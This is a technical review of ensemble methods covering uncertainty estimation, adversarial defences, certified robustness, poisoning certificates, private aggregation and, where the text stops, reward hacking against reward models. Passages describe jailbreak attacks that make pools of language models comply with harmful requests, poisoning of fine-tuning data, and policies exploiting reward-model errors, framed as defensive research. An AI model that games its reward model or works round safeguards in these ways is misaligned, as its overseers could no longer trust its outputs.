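Evidential networks, described in *Courtroom Analogy* (Yoon and Kim, 2026), output a range of possible label probabilities in a single run. Yoon and Kim report strong results for their own version, but also cite work questioning whether a network can learn to measure its own lack of knowledge from examples that each carry only one label. Such an example shows the correct label, but not how uncertain a well-informed observer would have been.

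*Asymmetric Duos* (2025) explains that copies fine-tuned from the same large pretrained model tend to end up with similar solutions, so even a full ensemble of them may lack useful disagreement. It proposes pairing the large model with a much smaller "sidekick" instead.

### Why agreement is not proof of correctness

If both members in the third row of the entropy table are confident in the wrong label, the disagreement is zero and the total entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the ensemble's output gives no sign of the error.

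Such errors are likely because the members of a deep ensemble all learn from the same data. If the data contain wrong labels, or a background that happens to accompany one class, every member can learn the same mistake. Jain and Bates found that disagreement captures variation from random starts and training order, but not variation from collecting a different training sample. The missed variation was about 11% as large as the captured variation for CIFAR-10, and about 66% as large for a set of 900 skin-lesion photographs. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable when the training set is small, as it often is in medicine.

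Confident errors also occur on entirely unfamiliar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of DNA from those classes and 60 others. The classifiers could only choose among the original ten classes, so every prediction for the unfamiliar bacteria was wrong. The deep ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were right.

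McAfee and Barnes point out that disagreement between models cannot detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes if the inputs look the same as before. For instance, if a new disease causes the same symptoms as an old one, networks trained before it appeared will still agree on the old diagnosis.

An operator who reviews only the cases on which the ensemble's members disagree will miss the errors on which they agree. A person also needs to check a random sample of the other cases. If reviewers found three errors in 300 of these, the true error rate for cases of this kind could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%.

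## Ensembles as a defence against adversarial examples

An attacker can search for inputs that lead an ensemble's members to the same wrong answer. Defenders use ensembles in the hope that this search will usually fail. To change a majority vote among five models, an altered input has to fool at least three of them, and models with different designs might have few adversarial examples in common.

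Ensembles are a weaker defence when adversarial examples transfer, meaning that images altered to fool one network also fool others. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) built one-step attacks on several ImageNet classifiers and tried the altered images on the others. One network, Inception v3, misclassified 69.6% of the images altered to fool it, and 43.8% and 42.1% of those altered to fool two networks of other designs. These figures overstate transfer somewhat because they include images that Inception v3 would have misclassified anyway. One likely reason for transfer, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues, is that networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile features.

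An attacker who knows all the members can compute the gradient of the ensemble's combined loss and search for a change to the input that fools them together, without relying on transfer between them. So even if adversarial examples for one model rarely fool another, there may still be many that fool both, and a direct search would find them.

### When averaging helps

An ensemble may give no protection even when its members are completely different. For example, suppose one linear classifier has weights w₁ = (2, 0) and uses only the first of two inputs, while another has weights w₂ = (0, 2) and uses only the second. On the input (0.5, 0.5), both have a margin of 1, and so does their average, which has weights (1, 1).

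Suppose the attacker can change each input by up to 0.3. Lowering the first input by 0.3 reduces the first member's margin to 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4. Lowering both inputs by 0.3 reduces the average's margin to 1 − 0.3 × (1 + 1) = 0.4 as well. Averaging doesn't help because the limit applies to each input separately, so the attacker can attack both members at full strength.

Now suppose that the limit is on the total Euclidean change, √(δ₁² + δ₂²) ≤ 0.6. Against one member, the attacker puts the whole change into one input, and the margin falls to 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2, so the member's prediction becomes wrong. Against the average, the attacker has to split the change between both inputs, and the margin falls only to 1 − 0.6 × √2, or about +0.15, so the prediction stays correct. If J members have equally large weights that point in unrelated directions, averaging them weakens this kind of attack by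 a factor of √J.

The usual limit for images applies to each pixel value separately, like the 0.3 limit in the example. Under such a limit, averaging linear classifiers helps only if the members respond in opposite ways to a change in the same input value. Members with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2) both have a margin of 1 on the input (1, 1), and an attacker with a limit of 0.3 can reduce either margin to 0.1. Their average has weights (0.5, 0.5), and its margin falls only to 0.7, because lowering either input value reduces one member's margin but raises the other's by half as much. The high transfer rates suggest that separately trained networks do not often conflict like this.

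Averaging does keep one guarantee under attack. For a convex loss,

worst loss of the average ≤ average of the members' worst losses,

because the attacker must use a single alteration on the left, while the right side allows a different one for each member. If every member is fragile, however, this guarantee is worth very little.

### Training on attacks against other models

Ensemble adversarial training uses several models during training but produces only one. It addresses a weakness of one-step adversarial training, which can teach a network to mask its gradient. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found this problem in an adversarially trained Inception v3. The network misclassified 26.6% of images altered using its own gradient, but 36.3% of images altered to fool an undefended Inception v4. An attack that uses the network's own gradient should succeed more often than one designed for another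 model, so the gradient was misleading.

Their remedy was to add attacks built on other models that had already finished training. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), each batch uses attacks from either the current model or one of the others, chosen at random. The model in training cannot weaken the other models' attacks by reshaping its own loss surface, because their strength does not depend on its weights, so it has to learn to classify the altered images correctly.

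One of the resulting ImageNet models won the first round of a 2017 competition in which the attackers could not see the defended models. The team then published the model, so attackers in the final round could use its weights, but most of the leading entries in that round still built on it.

The theoretical support for the method covers only black-box attacks that are not much stronger, on average, than those used in training. According to the review, the method converges more slowly and is slightly less accurate than standard adversarial training, and a one-step attack that begins with a small random shift still evades it. The method is therefore mainly a defence against attackers who cannot see the model.

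### Penalties that push members apart

Other methods keep several models in use and train them to have different weaknesses. Three well-known ones differ in what they try to make different:

- ADP, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), works on the scores for the wrong classes. The members should all give the correct class the highest score but disagree about the rest. On a photograph of a cat, one member might rank "dog" second and another "deer", so that a push towards "dog" moves them by different amounts.
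- *DVERGE* (2020) works on fragile features. The training program slightly alters a photograph, say of a ship, until one member's internal response resembles its response to a cat. It then trains the other members to label the altered photograph "ship", so that they learn not to rely on the pattern that misled the first.
- *TRS* (2021) works on gradients. It adds a penalty for every pair of members, which is high when their loss gradients point the same way or change quickly as the input changes.

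The first two methods can be written as additions to the ordinary loss. For ADP, the program minimises

sum of the members' losses − α × H(average prediction) − β × V²,

where H is entropy and V is the volume spanned by the members' scores for the wrong classes, after rescaling each list of scores to the same length. If two members give these classes scores in the same proportions, V is zero. *DVERGE* trains member i on

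sum over other members j of L(fᵢ(x̃ⱼ), yₛ),

where x̃ⱼ is the altered photograph that misleads member j, and yₛ is the photograph's original label. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) notes that the original version also included the ordinary loss on clean images, which the practical version drops.

Each of these penalties reduces a property that seems likely to let many inputs fool the whole ensemble. None of them directly measures whether an input can do so, and an attacker may find one that doesn't depend on that property.

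### Smoother members share more weaknesses

Making each member more robust can also make the members more alike. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) studied this in *LOTOS* by making models smoother, so that a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the output. The output changes by at most L times the size of the input change, where L is called the Lipschitz constant. They limited L by capping how much each layer of a network could amplify its input.

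If two models' losses both obey this limit, then for an attack of size ε built against either one,

difference between their losses under attack ≤ difference on clean inputs + 2Lε.

A smaller L forces the two losses closer together, so an attack that seriously damages one model is likely to damage the other too. The inequality does not guarantee that more attacks will transfer, since both losses could stay low, but more did in the paper's experiments. As the cap fell, individual networks became more robust, but an attack that fooled one network in an ensemble of three became more likely to fool the others.

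LOTOS is a method for correcting this. Each layer of a network amplifies one input direction most, which makes that direction a natural choice for an attacker. LOTOS penalises a layer for responding strongly to the direction that the corresponding layer of another ensemble member amplifies most. For convolutional layers, the kind most common in image classifiers, separating this one direction also largely separates the other strongly amplified ones. Applying the penalty only to the first layer worked nearly as well as applying it to all of them.

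The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered to fool a separate network, counting only images that were classified correctly before the attack.

| Training method | One network | Three members | Nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Smoothed | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| Smoothed, with LOTOS | – | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Combining nine smoothed networks was barely better than using one, so almost all the protection came from smoothing. With LOTOS, however, adding networks to the ensemble helped a great deal.

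The gain was much smaller in networks with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales internal signals and makes smoothness harder to control. In three-member ensembles of these networks, LOTOS raised accuracy from 35.2% to 36.3%. When the members were also adversarially trained, LOTOS raised accuracy from 60.9% to 61.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

All these figures come from attacks built on a separate network. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attacked individual members directly to measure transfer between them, but they did not report the ensemble's accuracy under a direct attack. The 45.1% is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the ensemble would be against an attacker who knows its members, and it is not comparable with robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

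### Ensemble defences that failed under better tests

Early ensemble defences often combined several weak methods in the hope that each would cover the others' gaps. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three such combinations. The best known, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on an image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. Its designers had reported that it distinguished altered images from normal ones with 99.74% accuracy, but the attacks in that test were designed without knowledge of the defence. When He and colleagues used attacks that took the defence into account, it failed on every image they tried, from both CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits.

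The second combination used one classifier for all ten digits and a group of specialists that each handled only some of them. The attacks again succeeded on every image, making all the relevant classifiers agree on the wrong digit. The changes to the images needed to fool this combination were 81% larger than for a single classifier but still small.

He and colleagues assembled the third combination themselves from three unrelated detectors of adversarial examples, and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. Evading all three increased the average change to an image from 0.11 to 0.18 in Euclidean distance, which was still imperceptible. The increase was small partly because images built to evade either of the first two detectors also evaded the third more than 90% of the time. The third detector therefore added little, even though images built to evade it evaded each of the others only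 about 20% of the time.

Three of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested in 2020 combined separately designed or trained classifiers. The table gives results for these three and for the 2024 defence "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". All the robust accuracies are for CIFAR-10 except those in the last row.

| Defence | Claimed robust accuracy | Remeasured |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, ε = 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
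| Error-correcting codes, ε = 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere, ε = 8/255 | 72% | 11% |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere, CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% |

ADP's original test stopped the attacks after ten steps, before they had converged. One warning sign was that ADP, which used no adversarial training, seemed more robust than an adversarially trained model at one perturbation budget (30.4% against 27.8%).

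In the error-correcting defence, each member learns a different way of dividing the ten classes into two groups, and the pattern of their answers identifies the class even if a few are wrong. The final calculation was numerically unstable, which masked the gradient. The defence's reported accuracy was nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changes that large can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. EMPIR combined one normal network with two that stored their internal values at very low precision, and its designers had not tested it against an adaptive attack.

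The 72% for "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" came from a larger, unreleased model, and Zhang and colleagues measured 62% under the original test when they trained the defence with the public code. The rest of the drop came from gradient masking, caused by the defence's random noise and its rule for combining the predictions of a network's layers. The rule reduces the influence of any layer or class with exceptionally high scores, then takes the third-highest score for each class. This is meant to stop an attacker from succeeding by fooling a single layer, but it made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

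A fragile network can still have gradients that produce recognisable features. When the designers started from a blank image and followed the gradient towards "cat", cat-like features appeared. This seemed a strong argument that the gradients were sound, since robust networks often have this property, but the network's remeasured accuracy was low.

A more direct check of the attack used in the original evaluation would have exposed the problem. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's final layer so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support a claim of robustness.

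### Counting the attacks needed against a pool

Transfer rates describe pairs of models, and attack success rates describe one model at a time. Neither gives the number of different attacks that would compromise a whole group. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure of this in October 2026. For a pool of M models,

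systemic adversarial robustness = (smallest number of altered inputs that together compromise a chosen share of the pool) / M.

Suppose an attacker can always fool every model in two pools of four, using a single altered input for all the models in the first pool but a separate one for each model in the second. The attack success rate is 100% for every model, but the systemic robustness is 1/4 in the first pool and 1 in the second.

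Finding the smallest set of attacks exactly is NP-hard. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search for one input that compromises as many models as possible, remove those models from the pool, and repeat. The number of attacks they find is an upper bound on the minimum, since a better search might find a smaller set.

The first experiments used pools of 20 classifiers of handwritten digits. Pools that differed in architecture and training data took more attacks to compromise than pools that differed only in their random starting weights. Every classifier in the most diverse pool was then trained further on 240,000 images labelled by the same teacher network. The number of attacks needed to compromise 85% of the pool fell substantially, although individual classifiers were about as easy to attack as before.

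Developers often train language models on the outputs of a stronger model, a practice called distillation. To test whether distillation has the same effect, the team trained two pools of language models on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, then on reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average number of distinct attacks needed to make every model in a pool comply with a harmful request.

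| Pool | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, mostly from one family | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The average number of attacks needed to compromise half of each pool matters more for a majority vote. Based on the published rates, this average fell from 1.22 to 1.01 in the six-model pool and from 2.04 to 1.40 in the eight-model pool. One attack was therefore typically enough to compromise half the models in the six-model pool.

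Some of the decline may come from further training in general, which can weaken a model's refusals, rather than from a common teacher. In a third pool, of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% after training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while systemic robustness fell by 15.0%. The larger fall in systemic robustness suggests that the models also came to share more weaknesses. A comparison with pools in which each model had a different teacher would separate the two effects more clearly. The digit classifiers give clearer evidence because their individual robustness hardly changed.

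Different suppliers are therefore weak evidence that an ensemble's models have different vulnerabilities, just as they are weak evidence that the models make different ordinary errors. Two suppliers may have trained their models on the same teacher model's outputs.

### Adversarially trained members at equal compute

Combining adversarially trained models should be more promising than combining fragile ones, but it also multiplies the resources needed, so a fair comparison is with one larger model that uses the same resources. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) made this comparison on CIFAR-10 by matching the number of weights. They tested the models against 500 steps of projected gradient descent, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

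| Model | Relative number of weights | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 1 | 44% |
| One wider adversarially trained network | 2 | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 2 | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 2 | 52% |
| Two networks without adversarial training | 2 | 2% |

Two separately trained networks and a single wider network each gained three points of robustness over one network of the original size. Training the two networks together gained another five points. Joint training generates adversarial examples against the average of the two networks' predictions and updates both networks to lower the loss of that average. Clean accuracy was 87% for the jointly trained pair and 85% for the wider network, so the extra robustness did not reduce clean accuracy.

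However, joint training does not produce several strong models. In one jointly trained ensemble of four, the members' clean accuracies ranged from 49% to 79%, while the ensemble reached 87.6%. The most robust member scored 43.9% when attacked alone, and the ensemble scored 49.7% under the strongest attack. The members had learned to depend on one another, so the ensemble resembles a single network with four branches. An operator could not remove a member, or use one as an independent check on the others, without losing much of the accuracy.

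The five-point advantage may also be an overestimate. Grefenstette and colleagues ran their strongest attack only on the four-member ensemble, where it lowered robust accuracy by about two points more than a standard 20-step attack did. The jointly trained pair and the wider network might each lose a similar amount.

More recent work has added further cooperation between members. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, train each member to concentrate on images about which the other members disagree, because its own prediction is likely to decide the outcome there. With three members, one term in the loss for a given image is multiplied by

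e^(μ × |difference between the other two members' probabilities for the correct class|).

With μ = 5, the multiplier is 1 if the other two agree exactly and about 55 if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The ensemble reached 52% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 36% for adversarially trained ensembles using ADP, 39% for those using TRS and 44% for those using DVERGE.

In the comparisons by Wang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, single 18-layer networks reached 46.7% to 49.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. The networks and training methods differ, so the comparison with ensembles is rough, but it suggests that the older diversity methods add little to ordinary adversarial training and may even reduce its benefit. Li and colleagues compared their method with other ensembles, not with a single network using the same amount of computation, so their higher figure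 does not show that an ensemble is the best use of that computation.

A developer with a fixed amount of computation would probably do better to try adding training images before joint training. On CIFAR-10, adding photographs raised one network's robust accuracy by almost nine points without making the network larger, while joint training gained five points over a wider network. Joint training might still help when combined with extra images, but the 2018 experiment used only the standard training set and did not measure this.

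## Voting schemes with provable guarantees

Testing an ensemble against attacks gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, but a vote can also give a lower bound. If an attacker can change only a limited number of votes, and the winning answer leads by more than those changes can erase, the attack cannot change the result. The same reasoning can limit how much a vote reveals about the training data.

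### Voting on noisy copies of an input

Randomised smoothing gets many votes from one classifier by adding random noise to the input. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add to each pixel value an independent random number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The prediction is the label that the classifier gives most often to noisy copies of the input.

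Let p be a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes over all possible noise. The prediction then stays the same for every change to the image whose Euclidean length is below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the certified radius is about 1.16. For p = 0.8 the radius is only 0.42, and for p = 0.5 it is zero.

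The proof works because changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, so the vote shares cannot change arbitrarily. In the worst case, the classifier's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the change, and the winner's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − length of the change/σ).

In the example, a change of length 1 could reduce the share from 99% to 63%, and a change of length 1.16 could reduce it to 50%, at which point another label might win. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

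Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so a program estimates them:

1. It classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common label as the candidate.
2. It classifies 100,000 new copies and counts the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count it calculates a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above 50%, the program returns the label and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

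The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on p is 99.993%, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies the limit is about 2.5σ.

### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated size. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, choosing the best of several noise levels for each radius:

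| Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger certificates but hides more of the image, which lowers clean accuracy.

These radii are small compared with the usual ImageNet budget, under which an attacker may change every pixel value by 4/255. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the total length of such a change can reach 6.1. A radius of 0.5 covers an even change of only about a third of a brightness level per value. The 49% is therefore not comparable with the robust accuracies on RobustBench, which come from attacks under the larger budget.

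Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer copies. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker may also be able to force abstentions by bringing the vote close to a tie, even within the certified radius.

Smoothing needs a classifier that recognises noisy images, and Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) instead cleans each noisy copy with an existing diffusion model and passes it to an existing classifier. This gave the best certified accuracy at the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but each ImageNet certificate required 10,000 runs of two networks with 857 million weights between them. At high noise levels the diffusion model misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives images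 unlike those it was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) raised certified accuracy by adversarially training the classifier on the worst of these errors.

The amount of computation required remains the main practical obstacle. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026), a certificate can still take hundreds or thousands of runs per input, although stopping early when the vote is clear reduces this number. The paper proposes a substitute that needs less computation, but its guarantee holds on average across inputs, not for each one.

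*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) made certification nearly ten times faster by calculating the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network. On CIFAR-10, it reports a certified accuracy of 86.1% when the absolute changes to all pixel values add up to at most 0.5, and 81.0% when that limit is raised to 3. The best earlier method in the comparison falls from 69.8% to 29.2%. But networks are not linear, so such a calculation proves something about the real network only if it also bounds the approximation error.

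A certificate can also understate robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) measured robustness up to 30 points above the certified level. Some of that gap may come from weak attacks, because the researchers built the attacks on a different model and then transferred them.

### Stable but wrong predictions

A certificate shows that a prediction will not change, but not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that assigns the same label to every image with 75% of the votes. With σ = 0.5, every image would receive a certificate of radius 0.34, although most of the labels would be wrong. Certified accuracy excludes these errors because researchers know the correct labels of test images. An operator usually does not know the correct labels, and an image that someone has already altered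 can receive a certificate for the wrong label.

The proof also doesn't cover other kinds of changes. Rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixel values substantially, so the total change may far exceed the radius even though a person sees the same object. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists separate versions of smoothing for rotation, translation and changes to a few pixels. It also cites a finding that smoothing can shrink the regions a classifier assigns to some classes, which makes accuracy uneven between classes.

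Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may even help attackers by revealing how far from an image they need to search. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also make the stronger claim that certificates may now provide more "security theater" than security. This is a fair warning about how people might read the word "guarantee", but if the original prediction is correct, a certificate still rules out every attack within its radius.

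### Smoothing a language model's prompt

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text because tokens come from a fixed list. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that take both images and text, but describes finding a suitable noise for text prompts as an open problem.

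SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence against jailbreaks, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and combines the language model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a single extra query can improve robustness by up to 20 times, with a modest loss of ordinary performance.

SmoothLLM's original certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds. In tests of two kinds of attack, success rates fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper therefore assumes only that the attack fails with at least a stated probability. If that probability is 80%, a majority vote over five copies blocks the attack 94.2% of the time. This calculation treats the copies as independent, which is realistic because the program draws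 each copy's changes separately.

Unlike smoothing for images, both versions make an assumption about the attack. The guarantee does not apply to a jailbreak that still works when misspelled.

### Voting across slices of the training data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defends against poisoned training data, which input smoothing does not address. It divides the training data into separate slices and trains one member on each. A fixed rule, such as one based on the sum of an image's pixel values, assigns each record to a slice. The rule uses only the record itself, so an attacker who adds one record cannot move the others to different slices. Bagging offers little protection because one record can appear in the training samples of many members.

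Adding or deleting a record therefore changes one slice and at most one vote. The proof holds no matter how that vote changes, so it does not depend on how the attack works.

Suppose that 150 of 250 members vote "cat", 70 vote "dog" and 30 vote for other labels. Each poisoned record can turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which reduces the lead of 80 by two. After 39 such records the vote is 111 to 109, and after 40 it is tied at 110. The result survives 40 poisoned records if the tie rule favours "cat" and 39 if it favours "dog". In general,

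changes survived = (lead − t)/2, rounded down,

where t is 0 if the winner also wins ties and 1 otherwise. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered record may belong in a different slice. The same vote therefore survives only 19 or 20 altered records.

More members allow a larger lead, but each learns from less data. The last column gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

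| Dataset | Slices | One member's accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

Digits are simple enough for a classifier to learn from 20 to 50 examples. On CIFAR-10, using 250 slices leaves only 200 images for each member, and both accuracy and the certificate get worse. A guarantee that covers nine changes among 50,000 images is weak for a classifier that is wrong almost 30% of the time. Computation is a smaller problem, since training all 50 members took about 75 minutes on one graphics processor.

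The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Every member can then learn general features from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels in its own slice. With 1,000 slices, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its guarantee held for half of the test images against 392 changed labels. It is useful when the images come from a trusted source but outsiders label them.

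### Poisoning certificates for language models

A pretrained language model needs little extra data to learn a new task, so training on small slices of the data reduces accuracy less. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 slices of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of a model with about one billion weights on each slice, and the copies voted on which tool to call. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to produce a different valid tool call, which is almost the highest value possible with 500 copies.

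Running the members one after another on a single processor increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them all in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

Longer responses are harder to certify because each token depends on the ones before it. If the ensemble members generated separate responses, a poisoned early token could change everything after it. They therefore vote on one token and add the winner to the response before voting on the next. They can also vote on whole phrases, which is faster, but slight differences in wording split the vote.

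Many changes to a response are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many poisoned records it would take to produce a particular harmful output. In the earlier example, 40 or 41 poisoned records could change the winner from "cat" to "dog". An attacker would need at least 75 to make a label with no votes win, since 75 would leave "cat" and the new label tied at 75 votes each.

With only 20 slices, the guarantees were weaker. On human preference data, the basic method certified that nine changes could not alter the first token for 10–46% of prompts, depending on the model. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised this range to 42–62%.

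The vote also helped where the proof did not apply. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than a 20-member ensemble can provably withstand. The attack's success rate on one model fell from 48.9% without voting to 5.7% with it, and voting reduced the rate in all 24 comparisons. But they used an existing attack, and an attack designed to defeat the vote might succeed more often.

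The certificate covers only the data used for fine-tuning. All 500 members start from the same pretrained model, so anything harmful already in that model could affect every vote. The certificate also does not cover jailbreaks or prompt injection, because they change the input rather than the training data.

### Noisy votes that protect private data

Separate slices can also protect the people whose records are in them. In private aggregation of teacher ensembles, or PATE, the members are called teachers, and each trains on its own slice of private data. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*:

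1. The teachers vote on the label of a public, unlabelled example.
2. The program adds random noise to each label's vote count and releases only the label with the highest noisy count.
3. After a fixed number of votes, a new model, the student, trains on the public examples and these labels.
4. The developer publishes the student and keeps the teachers secret.

The noise provides differential privacy. For any two training sets that differ in one record, and any set of possible results,

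probability with the record ≤ eᶜ × probability without it + f.

Here c is the privacy cost and f is a very small probability, such as one in 100,000. Researchers usually write ε for c, but this ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget. When c is 0.1, the record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from f. The factor rises to about 7 when c is 2 and about 3,000 when c is 8, which is a weak guarantee.

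One record can change only one teacher's vote, so the noise only has to hide a change in one vote. Privacy loss adds up over successive votes, but querying the finished student adds none. The limit on privacy loss holds for any method of attack, even if the attacker has the student's weights.

Privacy loss is smaller when the teachers agree strongly, because one vote then makes almost no difference to the result. Suppose 250 teachers choose between two labels, and the program adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 40 to each count. If the vote is 240 to 10, the leading label wins 99.9976% of the time, and moving one vote reduces this only to 99.9972%. If the vote is 126 to 124, moving one vote reduces the leader's chance from 51.4% to 50%. In the first case, a win for the other label would reveal more about that vote, but this happens only about once in 40,000 times.

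Taking agreement into account reduced the calculated privacy loss from 5.80 to 2.04 for 100 votes on handwritten digits, and from about 26 to 8.19 for 1,000 votes on house numbers. The lower figures depend on the private votes, so a developer who publishes these figures should add noise to them too.

Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, went further by allowing labels to be withheld. The program first adds noise to the highest vote count and gives the student a label only if the result passes a threshold. This avoids the votes that weaken privacy the most, which are also the most likely to give a wrong label. Papernot and colleagues also replaced the original noise with normally distributed noise, which produces fewer extreme values. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) later tried other noise distributions and found that the normal distribution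 was close to the best.

| Task | Version | Privacy cost | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2016 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 2018 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| House numbers | 2016 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| House numbers | 2018 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| 150 printed symbols | 2018 | 0.84 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

The printed symbols are the hardest test, with many classes and at least 10% of the training labels wrong. Adding privacy lowered accuracy there by nine points, even though the 65 million images were enough to train 5,000 teachers on 13,000 images each. With a small dataset, a developer must choose between a few teachers, whose votes the noise can easily overturn, and many poorly trained ones.

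The guarantee covers one record, and it covers a person with several records only if all those records are in the same slice. It does not protect the public examples or hide patterns shared by many people. The student can also still learn mistakes the teachers share.

PATE also needs public data similar to the private data, and such data may not exist for specialised medical or legal text. *Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts* (2025) notes that extensions of PATE to language models retain this requirement. Generating text takes many more votes than predicting a single label, and each vote can add to the privacy loss. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) applies a related idea to text under a different definition of privacy, and sets the amount of noise by how much ensemble members disagree.

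## Ensembles of reward models and adversarially trained reward models

Training a language model to get high scores from a reward model works like an attack on the reward model, because it reinforces whatever raises the score, including answers that the reward model overrates. Ensembles and adversarial training can both reduce this kind of reward hacking, but neither deals well with errors that all the available reward models share.

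### How optimisation finds a reward model's errors

A reward model R usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person has marked the better one. The standard loss is

−log σ( R(better answer) − R(worse answer) ),

where σ is the logistic function. The pairs come from ordinary language models, so the reward model has no training on the strange answers that a heavily optimised model may produce.

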